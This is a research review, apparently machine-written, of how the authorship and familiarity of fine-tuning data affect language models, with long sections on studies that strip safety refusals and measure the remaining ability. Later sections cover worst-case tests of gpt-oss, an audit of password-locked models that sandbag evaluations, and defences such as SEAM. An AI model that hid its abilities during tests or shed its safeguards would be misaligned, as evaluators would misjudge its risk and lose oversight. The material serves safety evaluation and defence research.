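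These results are better evidence for an effect of familiarity than the rewording experiment in *Shape of Thought*, because the questions stayed the same and every answer had passed the check. The control for quality is still incomplete, because the most probable answer may also be the clearest or most conventional one. The probability of a whole answer also falls with length, so the method will tend to pick short answers unless the score corrects for this. As with Chandra's experiments, the tests measured what base models learned rather than what they forgot.

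The answer a model finds most probable isn't always the most useful for training it, especially when the answers contain long reasoning. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) found that models gave relatively high probability to reasoning by Nemotron-Super and Magistral-Small, but reasoned no better after training on it. Reasoning by GPT-OSS-20B was very improbable and worked poorly too. Qwen-3-8B's reasoning was between these in probability and gave better results. Models may have little left to learn from very familiar text and may find very unfamiliar text too hard to learn from.

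Ordinary perplexity may be part of the problem. *Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* proposes putting one of the target model's own answers in the prompt before calculating a candidate answer's perplexity. A candidate that departs from the target's usual approach then becomes less probable, even if its individual words are predictable. This measure was better than ordinary perplexity for choosing effective training answers.

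### Long reasoning and improbable tokens

Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, compared the effects of training on correct and incorrect solutions written by the same model. Qwen3-4B wrote 16 solutions to each of 3,000 mathematics problems, producing 22,222 correct solutions and 25,778 incorrect ones. The researchers trained models from the Qwen and Llama families on either the correct or the incorrect solutions. On mathematics tests, the models trained on incorrect solutions achieved 97.7% of the accuracy and 94.7% of the improvement of those trained on correct ones.

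This is weaker evidence that quality hardly matters than it appears, for the same reason as Chandra's wrong-answer solutions. A long solution with one arithmetic slip still demonstrates how to break a problem into parts. The incorrect set also probably contained more of the harder problems, which may have made it more instructive. The results show that a model can learn from otherwise sound reasoning with local mistakes, though not from nonsense, as Chandra's flawed solutions show.

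Yu's group also tested what happens when improbable tokens have less influence. Instead of the usual −log *p*, an alternative loss uses −*p*, which gives the following gradient on the training token's logit:

$$\frac{\partial(-p_y)}{\partial z_y} = -p_y(1-p_y)$$

This is the ordinary gradient multiplied by *p<sub>y</sub>*. For a token with probability 0.9, the gradient shrinks only from −0.1 to −0.09, but for a token with probability 0.01, it shrinks from −0.99 to about −0.01. The effect is similar to the masking in Wu's experiments, which ignored improbable tokens altogether and prevented nearly all forgetting.

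The alternative loss worked better on simple solutions, which averaged 426 tokens, and much worse on complex ones, which averaged 9,062. The complex solutions often contained words such as "wait" and "alternatively", where the author questioned a step or tried another approach. Yu and colleagues argue that improbable tokens are mostly noise in simple solutions but are often part of the reasoning in complex ones. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B apparently did not learn when to stop when trained on the complex set with the alternative loss. Their answers averaged more than 20,000 tokens, compared with about 14,000 and 13,000 after ordinary SFT.

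The researchers didn't tune the settings separately for the two losses, so the size of the difference is uncertain. But the result suggests that ignoring improbable tokens has a drawback that Wu's short exercises would not have revealed.

### Borrowed style and unfamiliar facts

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained open models with up to 13 billion parameters on answers from ChatGPT, a more knowledgeable model. Crowd workers rated the results highly, but the models improved little on knowledge and problem-solving tasks that the training data didn't cover well. They had learned ChatGPT's confident, orderly style but not its accuracy. Style evidently transfers more easily than knowledge, so training on good answers doesn't guarantee a good model.

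Later work on reasoning has been more encouraging. Yu's group found that training Llama 3.1 8B on correct mathematics solutions by Qwen3-4B, a model half its size, raised its average on tests of general knowledge, science and programming from 25.7% to 32.2%. Long solutions apparently teach a way of working that carries over to other subjects. The group also trained two larger Qwen models only on problems they could already solve at least seven times out of eight. These models improved about as much as they did with a random selection of problems, so most of the benefit probably didn't come from new knowledge.

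In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) examined facts separately from style. They tested which trivia facts a model already knew, then trained it on mixtures with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts slowly. As it did so, it became more likely to give wrong answers about facts it had known before. Stopping training early avoided much of the harm.

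All the training answers in that study were correct, so errors in them can't have caused the damage. The study is evidence about unfamiliar content, which is a separate problem from unfamiliar style. Rewording an answer can make its style more familiar, but it won't help if the fact itself is new to the model.

False details in long reasoning seem to do less harm than this might suggest. Yu's group trained Qwen3-4B-Base on incorrect solutions and then tested it on the same problems. Its accuracy rose from 13.1% to 34.6%, close to the 36.4% it reached after training on correct solutions. If the model had mainly memorised the wrong answers, its accuracy should have fallen. A model can learn much else from a long solution, though, so this result may not extend to trivia answers, which contain little besides the fact.

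### Telling the causes apart by their symptoms

Training on poor answers should damage a model in somewhat different ways than training on unfamiliar ones. The table lists the expected effects of each. These predictions are based on evidence from harmless tasks, and no experiment has tested them together.

| Symptom | If the training answers were poor | If they were good but unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
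| Shorter or clumsier prose | The model repeats the author's awkward or confused writing | The model adopts the author's brevity or layout, even if the author wrote well |
| Wrong facts | Errors repeat false claims in the training answers or concern the same subjects | Errors also appear in subjects that the answers never mentioned |
| Missing reasoning steps | The model gives steps, but they are invalid or contradict each other | The model skips steps as the author did, but can supply them when asked |

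Shorter prose is the weakest sign that a model has lost ability. In *Rethinking Data Selection for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2024), models trained on short answers lost at least 79% of their comparisons. But when the researchers read 50 pairs of responses, they found that in 33 pairs both responses met the request about equally well. GPT-4 had preferred the more detailed response in those pairs, and the researchers also found the extra detail helpful. A model that has learned to be brief may therefore be less useful even if it has lost no knowledge.

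Evaluators can learn more from a model's wrong facts by comparing them with the training data. When Sun and colleagues compared added dialogues, Llama 3 8B's score on a broad knowledge test fell from 65.6% to 65.3% with its own text and to 60.3% with Llama 2 7B's dialogues about everyday life. Its arithmetic score fell much further, although everyday dialogues probably contain few arithmetic mistakes to copy. Losses on subjects so far from the content of the text suggest that the cause is unfamiliarity, or at least that it isn't specific errors in the answers.

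Reasoning is the hardest to judge. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) describes models trained on grade-school mathematics with written reasoning in which the researchers had shuffled some tokens. The models gave nearly as many correct answers as a model trained on intact reasoning, but none of their reasoning passed verification. But invalid steps don't prove that the training answers were poor, because the model trained on intact reasoning also wrote invalid steps when problems were harder than those it had trained on. More than half of these faulty solutions passed every check of syntax and arithmetic.

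## Studies that removed safeguards and measured what remained

Since 2023, several research groups have deliberately removed refusals from chat models and then tested what the models could still do. Their results are direct evidence of how removal affects model quality, but only indirect evidence of how the source of the training answers matters, because no group changed who wrote the answers while keeping everything else the same.

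### Who wrote the answers

Four of the main studies date from 2023, and each took its training answers from a different kind of source. Qi and colleagues used transcripts of red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into giving harmful answers. A model normally writes the answers in such transcripts, but Qi and colleagues don't say which one. *Shadow Alignment* (Yang, Wang and colleagues) used an older model's answers, with some of the grammar corrected by hand. *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues) used answers from a weaker model without refusals. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish) used synthetic answers, so presumably a model wrote them, but the researchers withheld the data and the exact method to make misuse harder.

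The two later studies don't identify who or what wrote their training answers. Kumar (2024) took the answers for *Overriding Safety Protections of Open-Source Models* from an existing collection. Dombrowski and colleagues made their own set for the *Safety Gap Toolkit* and call its answers high-quality.

None of the six groups reports training a model on compliant answers that the model itself wrote, so the most useful comparison, between the target model's own answers and those from another source, is missing. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge part of this gap, listing as a limitation that they used only one model to write the answers.

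Yang, Wang and colleagues chose a model over human writers to write the answers, partly to save money and partly because they expected its text to have low entropy, which would make it easier to learn without harming the target model's abilities. This is an early version of the argument from familiarity, but they never tested it against human answers. Low entropy also isn't quite the right property, because predictable text can still be very different from the target model's own.

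The table gives the main results. Scores are percentages, except on MT-Bench, where a judge model grades answers to open-ended questions on a scale of 1 to 10. Results marked "History" are from 2023 and concern models far behind current ones.

| Study | Author of the answers | Target model | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues, 2023 (history) | Red-teaming transcripts, author not stated | GPT-3.5 Turbo | MT-Bench | 8.00 | 7.46 |
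| Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023 (history) | Older model | Llama 2 13B Chat | Average of six tests | 55.8 | 55.1 |
| Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023 (history) | Older model | InternLM 7B | Average of six tests | 46.2 | 48.8 |
| Lermen and colleagues, 2023 (history) | Synthetic, author not disclosed | Llama 2 70B Chat | MMLU (multiple choice) | 62 | 63 |
| Lermen and colleagues, 2023 (history) | Synthetic, author not disclosed | Mixtral | MMLU (multiple choice) | 68.3 | 67.6 |
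| Zhan and colleagues, 2023 (history) | Weaker model without refusals | GPT-4 | MMLU (multiple choice) | 82.0 | 81.3 |
| Zhan and colleagues, 2023 (history) | Weaker model without refusals | GPT-3.5 Turbo | MMLU (multiple choice) | 69.0 | 68.7 |
| Kumar, 2024 | Not stated | Llama 3.1 8B | Trivia accuracy | 55.1 | 52.1 |
| Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025 | Not stated | Llama 3.1 8B | Biology (multiple choice) | 73 | 73 |
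| Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025 | Not stated | Llama 3.1 8B | Quality of trivia answers | 93 | 70 |
| Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025 | Not stated | Llama 3.1 405B | Quality of trivia answers | 97 | 92 |

Most of the scores hardly change, and early researchers generally concluded that removing safeguards does little harm to a model's quality. That conclusion depends heavily on which tests they chose.

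### What the early tests could detect

Lermen and colleagues measured model quality only with multiple-choice tests, MMLU and HellaSwag. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most likely ending for a short passage. Their altered Llama 2 70B refused about 1% of harmful requests, and its accuracy rose by a point on both tests. Their altered Mixtral lost 0.7 points on each. These scores are weak evidence of fluency or of reasoning that takes several steps.

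Zhan's group used a wider range of tests and concluded that training GPT-4 on a weaker model's answers had not made it less useful. The altered model scored lower on four of the five tests, though only by 0.7 to 3 points. The exception was TruthfulQA, where the group expected the model to be untruthful and so measured only whether its answers were informative. A model that hedges less will score higher on that measure whether or not its answers are right.

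The group's arithmetic scores also look wrong. GPT-3.5 Turbo solved 2% of the GSM8K problems before training and 3% after, and GPT-4 went from 37% to 35%. Llama 2 7B Chat, a much weaker model, solved 26% in the *Shadow Alignment* experiments. The GPT models probably had no room to write out their working, or the scoring script rejected correct answers because of their format. A test on which a capable model starts at 2% can't show whether training has damaged its reasoning.

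*Shadow Alignment* covers the most models of the four early studies, with eight chat models from five organisations. Removing the safeguards changed the models' average scores over six tests by −1.0 to +2.6 points, which the researchers call negligible. Some scores on single tests changed more. On a set of difficult reasoning tasks, Falcon 7B fell from 27.2% to 20.8% and Baichuan 2 13B rose from 41.3% to 49.6%. The researchers suggest that safety training had restricted some of the models and that removing it restored their ability. That is possible, but these tasks require answers in a particular form, so a change in how a model lays out its answers could also move the score by several points.

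Results on arithmetic were more consistent. Seven of the eight models solved fewer GSM8K problems after removal, with losses of 0.4 to 3 points. Only Falcon improved, and it was already very poor at arithmetic. Each loss is small enough to be chance, but seven losses out of eight at least suggest a real effect. GSM8K is also one of the few tests in the set that require a model to write out its reasoning.

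Qi and colleagues used MT-Bench, the only early measure in the table that depends entirely on written answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo's score fell from 8.00 to 7.46 after training on the red-teaming transcripts, and to 6.68 after training on the harmless Alpaca data. The group thought the larger drop unsurprising because OpenAI had already tuned the model carefully, and training it on another general instruction set was likely to make it worse.

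The same study comes closest to comparing answers from different sources. Qi's group also wrote a small removal set by hand, and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 6.62 after training on it, compared with 7.46 after training on the transcripts. Human authorship could explain the lower score, but so could any of three other differences. The handwritten set was a tenth of the size, the model went through it more times, and its answers all imitated an artificial style that no person would naturally use.

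### The *Safety Gap* study

Dombrowski and colleagues published the most detailed measurements so far. They studied six models from the Llama 3 family, with 1 to 405 billion parameters, and five from the Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 to 72 billion. At the time, they found no public evidence that leading developers of open-weight models were rigorously testing their models with the safeguards removed. OpenAI has since run such tests on its gpt-oss models.

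The researchers altered each model in up to four ways. They trained one version on a small set of harmful requests with compliant answers. They trained two others on harmless answers, one on a small set and the other on a set twenty times larger, to imitate a developer who weakens refusals by accident. They made the fourth using refusal ablation. They then measured how often each version complied with dangerous requests and how well it did on multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects, and had Claude 3.5 Haiku rate its answers to 100 trivia questions.

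After training on the harmful set, multiple-choice accuracy in biology, chemistry and computer security stayed within 2 points of its starting value for the Llama models and four of the five Qwen models. The smallest Qwen model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, lost 6 points in biology and 5 in chemistry.

The trivia scores are very different. The table gives the judge's ratings, as percentages.

| Model | Original | Harmful answers | Harmless answers, small set | Harmless answers, large set | Refusal ablation |
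|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 80 | 58 | 65 | 73 | 81 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 89 | 74 | 73 | 76 | 87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93 | 70 | 83 | 81 | 92 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 96 | 85 | 85 | 88 | 95 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 97 | 84 | 87 | 90 | 98 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 97 | 92 | 91 | 89 | not tested |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 69 | 55 | 56 | 57 | not tested |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 87 | 69 | 68 | 71 | 82 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 93 | 88 | 87 | 77 | 93 |
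| Qwen2.5 32B | 95 | 88 | 83 | 84 | 94 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 97 | 89 | 86 | 84 | 97 |

After training on the harmful set, the Llama models lost between 5 and 23 points and the Qwen models between 5 and 18. These losses are a little smaller than the 10 to 30 points that Dombrowski and colleagues describe as typical.

With only 100 questions, chance could explain a loss of 5 points but is very unlikely to explain a loss of 20. All 33 fine-tuned versions in the table scored below their originals, but these are not 33 independent confirmations, because the same judge scored every version on the same questions. If that judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, gives lower scores for some habit that all three training sets taught, the habit will have lowered every version's score.

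Larger models generally lost less, although Llama 3.1 8B lost more than Llama 3.2 1B. In the Llama family, this trend could partly be an effect of the learning rate, which the researchers set lower for the largest models when they trained on the harmful set. The Qwen models' learning rates didn't fall with size, yet the two smallest lost 14 and 18 points while the other three lost between 5 and 8. This makes the learning-rate explanation less likely and suggests that size itself helps.

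The harmless answers lowered the scores too, so harmful content can't be the whole cause of the loss. In six of the eleven models, at least one of the harmless sets did more damage than the harmful one. The large harmless set even reduced multiple-choice accuracy in some of the bigger models. In computer security, accuracy fell by 8 points for Qwen2.5 32B and 9 points for Qwen2.5 72B. Training those models on the large harmless set took roughly ten times as many updates as training them on the harmful set, so the longer training may be responsible.

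Losing refusals doesn't explain the decline either. Refusal ablation changed the trivia score by 2 points or less in eight of the nine models tested and lowered it by 5 points in the ninth, Qwen2.5 1.5B. A difference in how many refusals remained doesn't account for the gap between ablation and fine-tuning. Microsoft researchers reported in 2026 that reinforcement learning had removed safeguards while largely preserving usefulness. Qwen2.5 0.5B had few refusals to lose, since it complied with about three quarters of the dangerous requests before any fine-tuning, yet its trivia score fell by 14 points after training on the harmful set.

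Ablation did well partly because the researchers accepted an edit only if it barely changed the model's output on harmless prompts, and trivia questions are harmless prompts. Fine-tuning had no such constraint. The comparison shows that removing refusals needn't make a model's answers worse, so the training on completions probably caused the damage.

One possibility is that the training answers were too unlike the models' own. The harmful examples the researchers printed are only a few sentences long, and consist of an agreement to help, a very general first step and a request for more information. A chat model asked the same kind of question on a harmless subject would more likely write a full, organised reply. A model that has learned this shorter style could easily give thinner answers to trivia questions.

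The harmless answers also have weaknesses. One printed example answers a question about reducing a carbon footprint in two long sentences, the first of which is ungrammatical. Many of the others are refusals. Because the harmless sets differ from the harmful one in quality, style and subject, they aren't a clean control for it. To test the effect of the answers' source, the researchers would have needed to train another version of each model on the same requests with answers from a different author.

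### Why written answers and multiple choice disagree

The discrepancy between the two measures affects the study's main estimate. Dombrowski and colleagues calculate a model's effective dangerous capability by multiplying its multiple-choice accuracy by the share of dangerous requests it complies with. After training on the harmful set, Llama 3.1 8B had 73% accuracy in biology and complied with 73% of the biological requests, for an estimate of 0.53. The original model's estimate was about zero because it refused nearly all the requests.

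That calculation leaves out the fall in trivia quality, which for Llama 3.1 8B was about a quarter, from 93 to 70. If the model's written answers on dangerous subjects declined by the same proportion, the estimate would be about 0.40 instead of 0.53. The researchers couldn't check this because they had no set of dangerous questions with expert answers to mark against. They acknowledge that the estimate will be too high if a model is worse at answering dangerous questions than the multiple-choice test implies.

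The judge may also have made the opposite error and penalised style rather than ability. Kumar's results give some reason to suspect this. He removed safeguards from a compressed version of the same Llama 3.1 8B and tested it on 1,000 trivia questions. It answered 52.1% correctly, compared with 55.1% before. That 3-point loss could be chance, and it is much smaller than the 23-point loss that Dombrowski's judge recorded. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different questions and different removal data, but the difference is what one would expect if removing safeguards left most of the model's factual knowledge intact and made it worse at presenting that knowledge.

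Qi and colleagues found almost the reverse of the *Safety Gap* pattern on a set of legal tasks. After training on the red-teaming transcripts, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored lower on all four tasks with yes-or-no or multiple-choice answers and higher on all three that required more open-ended answers.

| Legal task | Form of answer | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplying a citation | Free | 3.8 | 7.5 |
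| Successor liability | Free, several labels | 12.5 | 21.4 |
| Extracting a definition | Free | 82.1 | 83.6 |
| Checking a citation | Yes or no | 51.8 | 50.0 |
| Legal reasoning about causality | Yes or no | 70.9 | 59.8 |
| Standard of effort in a merger agreement | Multiple choice | 65.7 | 59.1 |
| Diversity jurisdiction | Yes or no | 59.9 | 57.5 |

Differences in scoring may explain part of the contradiction. The *Safety Gap* study scored multiple-choice questions by the probabilities of the four answer letters, so phrasing couldn't affect the results. Qi's group required short answers to match the correct text exactly, so a model that had learned to open with a friendly sentence would fail even if it then gave the correct answer.

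The gains on free responses could come from a loss of caution. Qi's group asked for ten real cases relevant to fair use in copyright law. The original GPT-3.5 Turbo offered hypothetical cases with invented citations, while the altered model mostly listed real ones. The harmful transcripts probably hadn't taught the model copyright law. More plausibly, safety training had made it evasive about legal questions, and removal undid that. Models don't evade trivia questions in this way, so those in the *Safety Gap* study had nothing to regain. If so, a free-answer score after removal reflects both the loss of caution and any damage to the model, and the two can partly cancel. An evaluator who tests only subjects on which the model used to hedge could therefore miss the damage.

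### Uncertainty and false statements

Unlike the others, Kumar's study measured how sure a model is of its answers and how easily a false statement can change them. He calls these changes knowledge drift. He trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on harmful prompts with compliant answers and a second copy on the same prompts with refusals. Both copies and the original then answered trivia questions in three conditions. In the first, the prompt contained only the question, such as which country Angola gained independence from in 1975. In the second, a false statement came before the question, such as that Angola had gained independence from Spain. In the third, an irrelevant statement came before it, such as one about the winner of a Super Bowl.

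| Version of the model | Question alone (%) | After a false statement (%) | After an irrelevant statement (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.1 | 49.2 | 48.0 |
| Trained on harmful answers | 52.1 | 29.1 | 48.8 |
| Trained on refusals | 55.5 | 44.4 | 45.2 |

The false statement lowered the harmful version's score by 23 points, compared with 6 for the original and 11 for the version trained on refusals. With 1,000 questions, that difference is much too large to be due to chance.

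The harmful version was also less certain of its answers. Kumar measured this by the perplexity of the answers each model wrote, which is higher when the model assigns lower probability to its own words. When the models were given only the question, correct answers had an average perplexity of 1.22 in the original, 1.23 in the version trained on refusals and 1.42 in the harmful version. The average probability of a token in those answers fell from 0.87 to 0.78.

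Kumar concludes that harmful fine-tuning makes a model uncertain and less truthful. The change in certainty seems real, but the term "knowledge drift" implies a loss of knowledge that the results don't show. The harmful version did about as well as the original when given only the question, and slightly better after an irrelevant statement. It went wrong mainly when the prompt contained a false answer, and it was then more confident in its wrong answers than the original was in its own (perplexity of 1.43 against 1.56). This looks more like a tendency to go along with the user than like forgetting. Removal data reinforces that tendency, since every example teaches the model to accept a request it would have refused.

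The version trained on refusals used the same prompts and training procedure as the harmful version, so neither can explain why only the harmful version became less certain. But refusals are short and formulaic, and Llama 3.1 already writes text like them, so training on them should hardly change the model. The compliant answers were probably longer, came from an unknown author and were much less like what the model would normally write in response to those prompts. The extra uncertainty could come from the harmful content, the unfamiliar style or the greater length.

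A better control would have been training on the same author's compliant answers to harmless questions, which would have kept the style and removed the harm. Training another version on answers in Llama's own words would have directly tested whether the source of the answers mattered. Without these comparisons, the study shows that this removal data changed the model in ways that a plain accuracy score does not capture, but it does not show why.

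### How far the studies can be compared

The first table does not isolate the effect of the source of the training answers, although one row uses a weaker model's answers and another uses red-teaming transcripts. The same June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo appears twice. It lost 0.54 points out of 10 after training on the transcripts and 0.3 points out of 100 after training on a weaker model's answers. The first figure comes from graded conversation and the second from multiple choice, and the *Safety Gap* results show that these two measures can diverge widely in a single model. OpenAI's fine-tuning service also hid most of the training settings, so nobody could match the two runs even now.

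The removal sets in the table range from about fifty examples to several thousand, and training passed over them anywhere from once to many times. Yang, Wang and colleagues found that more data made their Llama 2 model both more harmful and less helpful, so a larger drop in quality in one study may only reflect a larger dataset. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, and none was trained to reason at length before answering.

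The studies' results differ even on how safe the models were to begin with. Kumar counted 59% of the original Llama 3.1 8B's responses to harmful requests as unsafe, while Dombrowski's group found that it complied with 2% or less. Kumar tested a compressed version, and the two studies used different requests and judge models. Qi and colleagues showed how much the judge alone can matter by scoring the same responses from an altered GPT-3.5 Turbo with several tools. GPT-4 rated 89% of them fully harmful, a search for stock refusal phrases put the figure at 77%, and OpenAI's moderation filter, which mainly detects toxic or explicit text, flagged 10%.

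Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, found that fine-tuned models sometimes respond to safety prompts incoherently, and that automatic judges are unreliable on such text. A study that removes safeguards may therefore miscount refusals in the models whose writing has suffered most. The paper also found that the apparent effect of fine-tuning on safety can change with the choice of benchmark or judge. Earlier, Fraser and colleagues at the same institution found surprisingly large differences in safety scores after seemingly trivial changes to the fine-tuning set-up.

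The *Safety Gap* scores show roughly how much results can vary when the training answers have the same author. All eleven models trained on the same harmful answers, and their losses on the trivia questions ranged from 5 to 23 points. The two harmless sets came from a single source and differed mainly in size. Llama 3.2 1B lost 7 points with the larger set and 15 with the smaller one, while Qwen2.5 7B lost 16 with the larger set and 6 with the smaller one. Two studies whose training answers had different authors could therefore differ by ten points even if authorship had no effect.

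## Worst-case tests by developers and tests of defences

Most of the removal studies tested models that people could already download. Developers can run similar tests before they release a model's weights, when the results can still affect whether they release them. Accuracy matters more in these tests because a developer can't recall weights that others have copied.

Testing a model with its refusals intact can badly understate its ability. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tested gpt-oss, its family of open-weight reasoning models, before release. On one set of long-form questions about biological threats, the model scored about zero because it refused to answer. After OpenAI trained it to comply and to make better use of a web browser, it scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%.

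### How damage biases a risk estimate

Removing the refusals corrects that error but can introduce a smaller one in the same direction. Suppose that a model without refusals would answer a share *A* of dangerous questions correctly. The evaluator's altered version complies with a share *c* of the questions, and the training has cost it a share *d* of its ability. Its measured score is then roughly

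$$M = c\,(1-d)\,A$$

The evaluator can find *c* by counting refusals. It is much harder to find *d*, because that requires a comparison with an undamaged model that doesn't refuse, which is exactly what the evaluator lacks. If *A* is 54%, *c* is 1 and *d* is one tenth, the measured score is 48.6%. A developer whose policy was to withhold any model that scored 50% or more would release this one, and someone who removed the refusals with less damage would have a model above the limit. (These figures are invented.)

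Evaluators can estimate *d* using harmless tasks, because the original model will attempt them, but these tasks must draw on similar skills to the dangerous ones. Training on the dangerous subject can also hide the damage. If new knowledge adds 10 points and poor training answers take away 4, the evaluator sees only a gain of 6.

### OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues worked mainly on the larger of the two gpt-oss models. They removed its refusals with RL that rewarded answers complying with unsafe prompts, and in separate experiments tried to improve its biology and cybersecurity abilities. Because the training was RL, the compliant answers were on-policy. Refusals fell to nearly zero and scores held on benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, though the paper gives no GPQA scores from before and after the training. It describes the method only in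 outline to avoid helping people misuse it.

GPQA is a multiple-choice test, and *Safety Gap* showed that multiple-choice accuracy can stay the same while written answers get worse. That is less of a concern here because gpt-oss reasons in writing before it chooses an answer, and the researchers used its highest reasoning setting. Its score would probably have fallen if it could no longer follow a long argument, but might not have if its final answers had only become curt or disorganised.

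The cybersecurity tests are better for detecting damage because the original gpt-oss never refused them, so lost refusals can't explain a change in score. They also require many steps with software tools. After RL on easier security puzzles, the model scored slightly higher than the original on professional-level ones, although the difference was within the margin of error. RL on the model's own attempts evidently did little harm to its ability to carry out long tasks. However, this training was not meant to remove refusals, and practice on similar puzzles could have offset a small loss.

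Wallace's group cites earlier work that removed safeguards with SFT, but doesn't report training gpt-oss on compliant answers from an outside author and comparing its quality with that of the RL version, which is the comparison that matters most for provenance. The result shows that a model can lose its refusals by training on its own answers and still do well on GPQA, but not that outside answers would have done more damage. Even if they had, the source of the answers might not be the cause, because RL differs from SFT in other ways. Earlier experiments do suggest, though, that training on the model's current answers is the main reason RL changes a model less.

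The researchers did compare sources on a different task. They collected successful solutions to security puzzles from an internal precursor of o3 and fine-tuned gpt-oss on them with SFT. They also had gpt-oss reword each message to reduce the mismatch, much as Yang's group did with harmless instructions in 2024. Neither the original nor the reworded solutions improved the model's score.

This is only weak evidence against the familiarity account. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the model's failures to general problems such as poor time management and giving up too soon, which worked solutions may do little to fix. If the model had little to gain from the solutions, their wording could hardly affect the score. The experiment also measured improvement on the task, whereas most of the evidence for familiarity concerns the loss of other abilities.

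Small amounts of damage could still affect OpenAI's conclusions because some of the comparisons were close. In biology, the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point above o3 on one internal test and below it on the others. On four external tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, the two models performed about equally well on average. If training had lowered gpt-oss's scores on those tests by 3 points, an undamaged version would have scored higher than o3. The o3 used for comparison in biology was also a version without refusals, so any damage to it would have lowered the scores against which gpt-oss was compared.

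The comparison with other open-weight models is biased in the opposite direction. OpenAI didn't give those models the same training or tools, so it probably underestimated their worst-case ability and overstated how much gpt-oss added to the existing risk. The researchers acknowledge this. They also list reasons why their tests may have fallen short of gpt-oss's full ability, including small training sets, simple tools and the lack of further pre-training, but not damage from the training itself.

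### The sandbagging audit

In the audit by the UK AI Security Institute and its partners, training models to comply with harmful requests did noticeably reduce their performance. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) studied sandbagging, in which models hide their abilities during tests. One team trained five models, some of which deliberately did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. Another team tried to identify the sandbagging models.

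One of the second team's methods was to train the models to give helpful answers to harmful requests. Earlier studies had found that this could restore hidden abilities, perhaps because holding back in a test resembles refusing, but it did not restore them in this audit. Refusals soon fell to nearly zero, but performance on most tasks also fell significantly. Trying other training settings after the game produced no significant improvement.

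The audit is unusual because the researchers could measure a sandbagging model's full ability by supplying the password. An evaluator who relied on compliance training without the password would have measured a score that was too low before the training and an even lower one after it. The evaluator might also have concluded from the absence of refusals that the model was now showing its full ability.

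The decline is consistent with the familiarity account, but the audit doesn't isolate that cause. Taylor and colleagues note that the earlier studies often used compliance data much closer in subject to the tests. That training may have helped partly by giving the models practice in relevant subjects, offsetting any damage.

Training on one correct demonstration of a test task fully restored the sandbagging models' performance on that task. The demonstrations available to the team came from Claude Opus 4.1, a stronger model from another developer, while both sandbagging models in the final game were versions of Llama 3.3 70B. This result also counts against the simplest form of the account, in which any outside text makes a model worse. A single example probably has too little text to change a model's general style, and it shows the behaviour that the test requires. The harm from outside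 text may therefore depend on how much of it the model trains on and whether it teaches something useful.

Taylor's group expects a greater problem with reasoning models, because training on another model's demonstrations could disrupt the distinctive way of reasoning they often develop. The researchers suggest using RL instead when evaluators can judge the results reliably. Their own sandbagging models did not reason at length in this way, so the warning is a prediction that the audit did not test.

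### Defences that try to cause damage

The loss of ability that biases an evaluator's test would be useful to a developer if it also occurred when someone misused the model. Two defences published in 2025 leave the released model's abilities intact but aim to make it lose them if someone fine-tunes it on harmful data.

In *SDD*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) train a model to respond to harmful requests with well-written answers on unrelated subjects. For example, a request for help with bullying might produce a short biography of a novelist. Anyone who later trains the model to comply has to make such answers less likely, which the researchers argue will also weaken the model's general ability to write good answers.

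Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, take a more direct approach with a method called SEAM. They compute the gradient of the loss on harmful examples, *g<sub>a</sub>*, and on harmless ones, *g<sub>b</sub>*, and train the model so that the two point in opposite directions. A small training step of size *η* on harmful data then changes the harmless loss *L<sub>b</sub>* as follows:

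$$L_b(\theta-\eta g_a) \approx L_b(\theta)-\eta\,g_a\cdot g_b$$

While the gradients point in opposite directions, their dot product is negative, so each step towards compliance raises the loss on harmless text and makes the model worse at ordinary tasks. SEAM also trains the model on refusals and makes harmful answers less likely, so an attacker needs more steps to reach them.

The table shows results as percentages, before and after harmful fine-tuning. The SDD results are for Llama 2 7B Chat. The SEAM results are for Llama 2 7B after the strongest attack in one experiment, and they are averages over four multiple-choice tests.

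| Defence and test | Defended, before | Defended, after | Undefended, before | Undefended, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDD, MMLU | 47.0 | 29.3 | 46.4 | Not reported |
| SDD, OpenBookQA (science questions) | 33.0 | 13.8 | 33.4 | Not reported |
| SEAM, average of four tests | 50.9 | 26.6 | 51.6 | 48.9 |

The model defended with SEAM lost 24.3 points and the undefended model lost 2.7, so the defence seems to account for about 22 points of the loss. Wang and colleagues also trained a version without the part of the method that opposes the gradients. That version's general ability stayed largely intact under attack, which is good evidence that this part causes the collapse.

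However, the collapse depended on the strength of the attack. After the weakest attack in the same experiment, SEAM's model still averaged 49.7% on the general tests, and its harmfulness score was 11.7%, compared with 27.1% for the undefended model. This attack narrowly succeeded by the rule Wang's group uses elsewhere in the paper, which counts a model as compromised if its harmfulness exceeds 10% while its general score stays above 30%.

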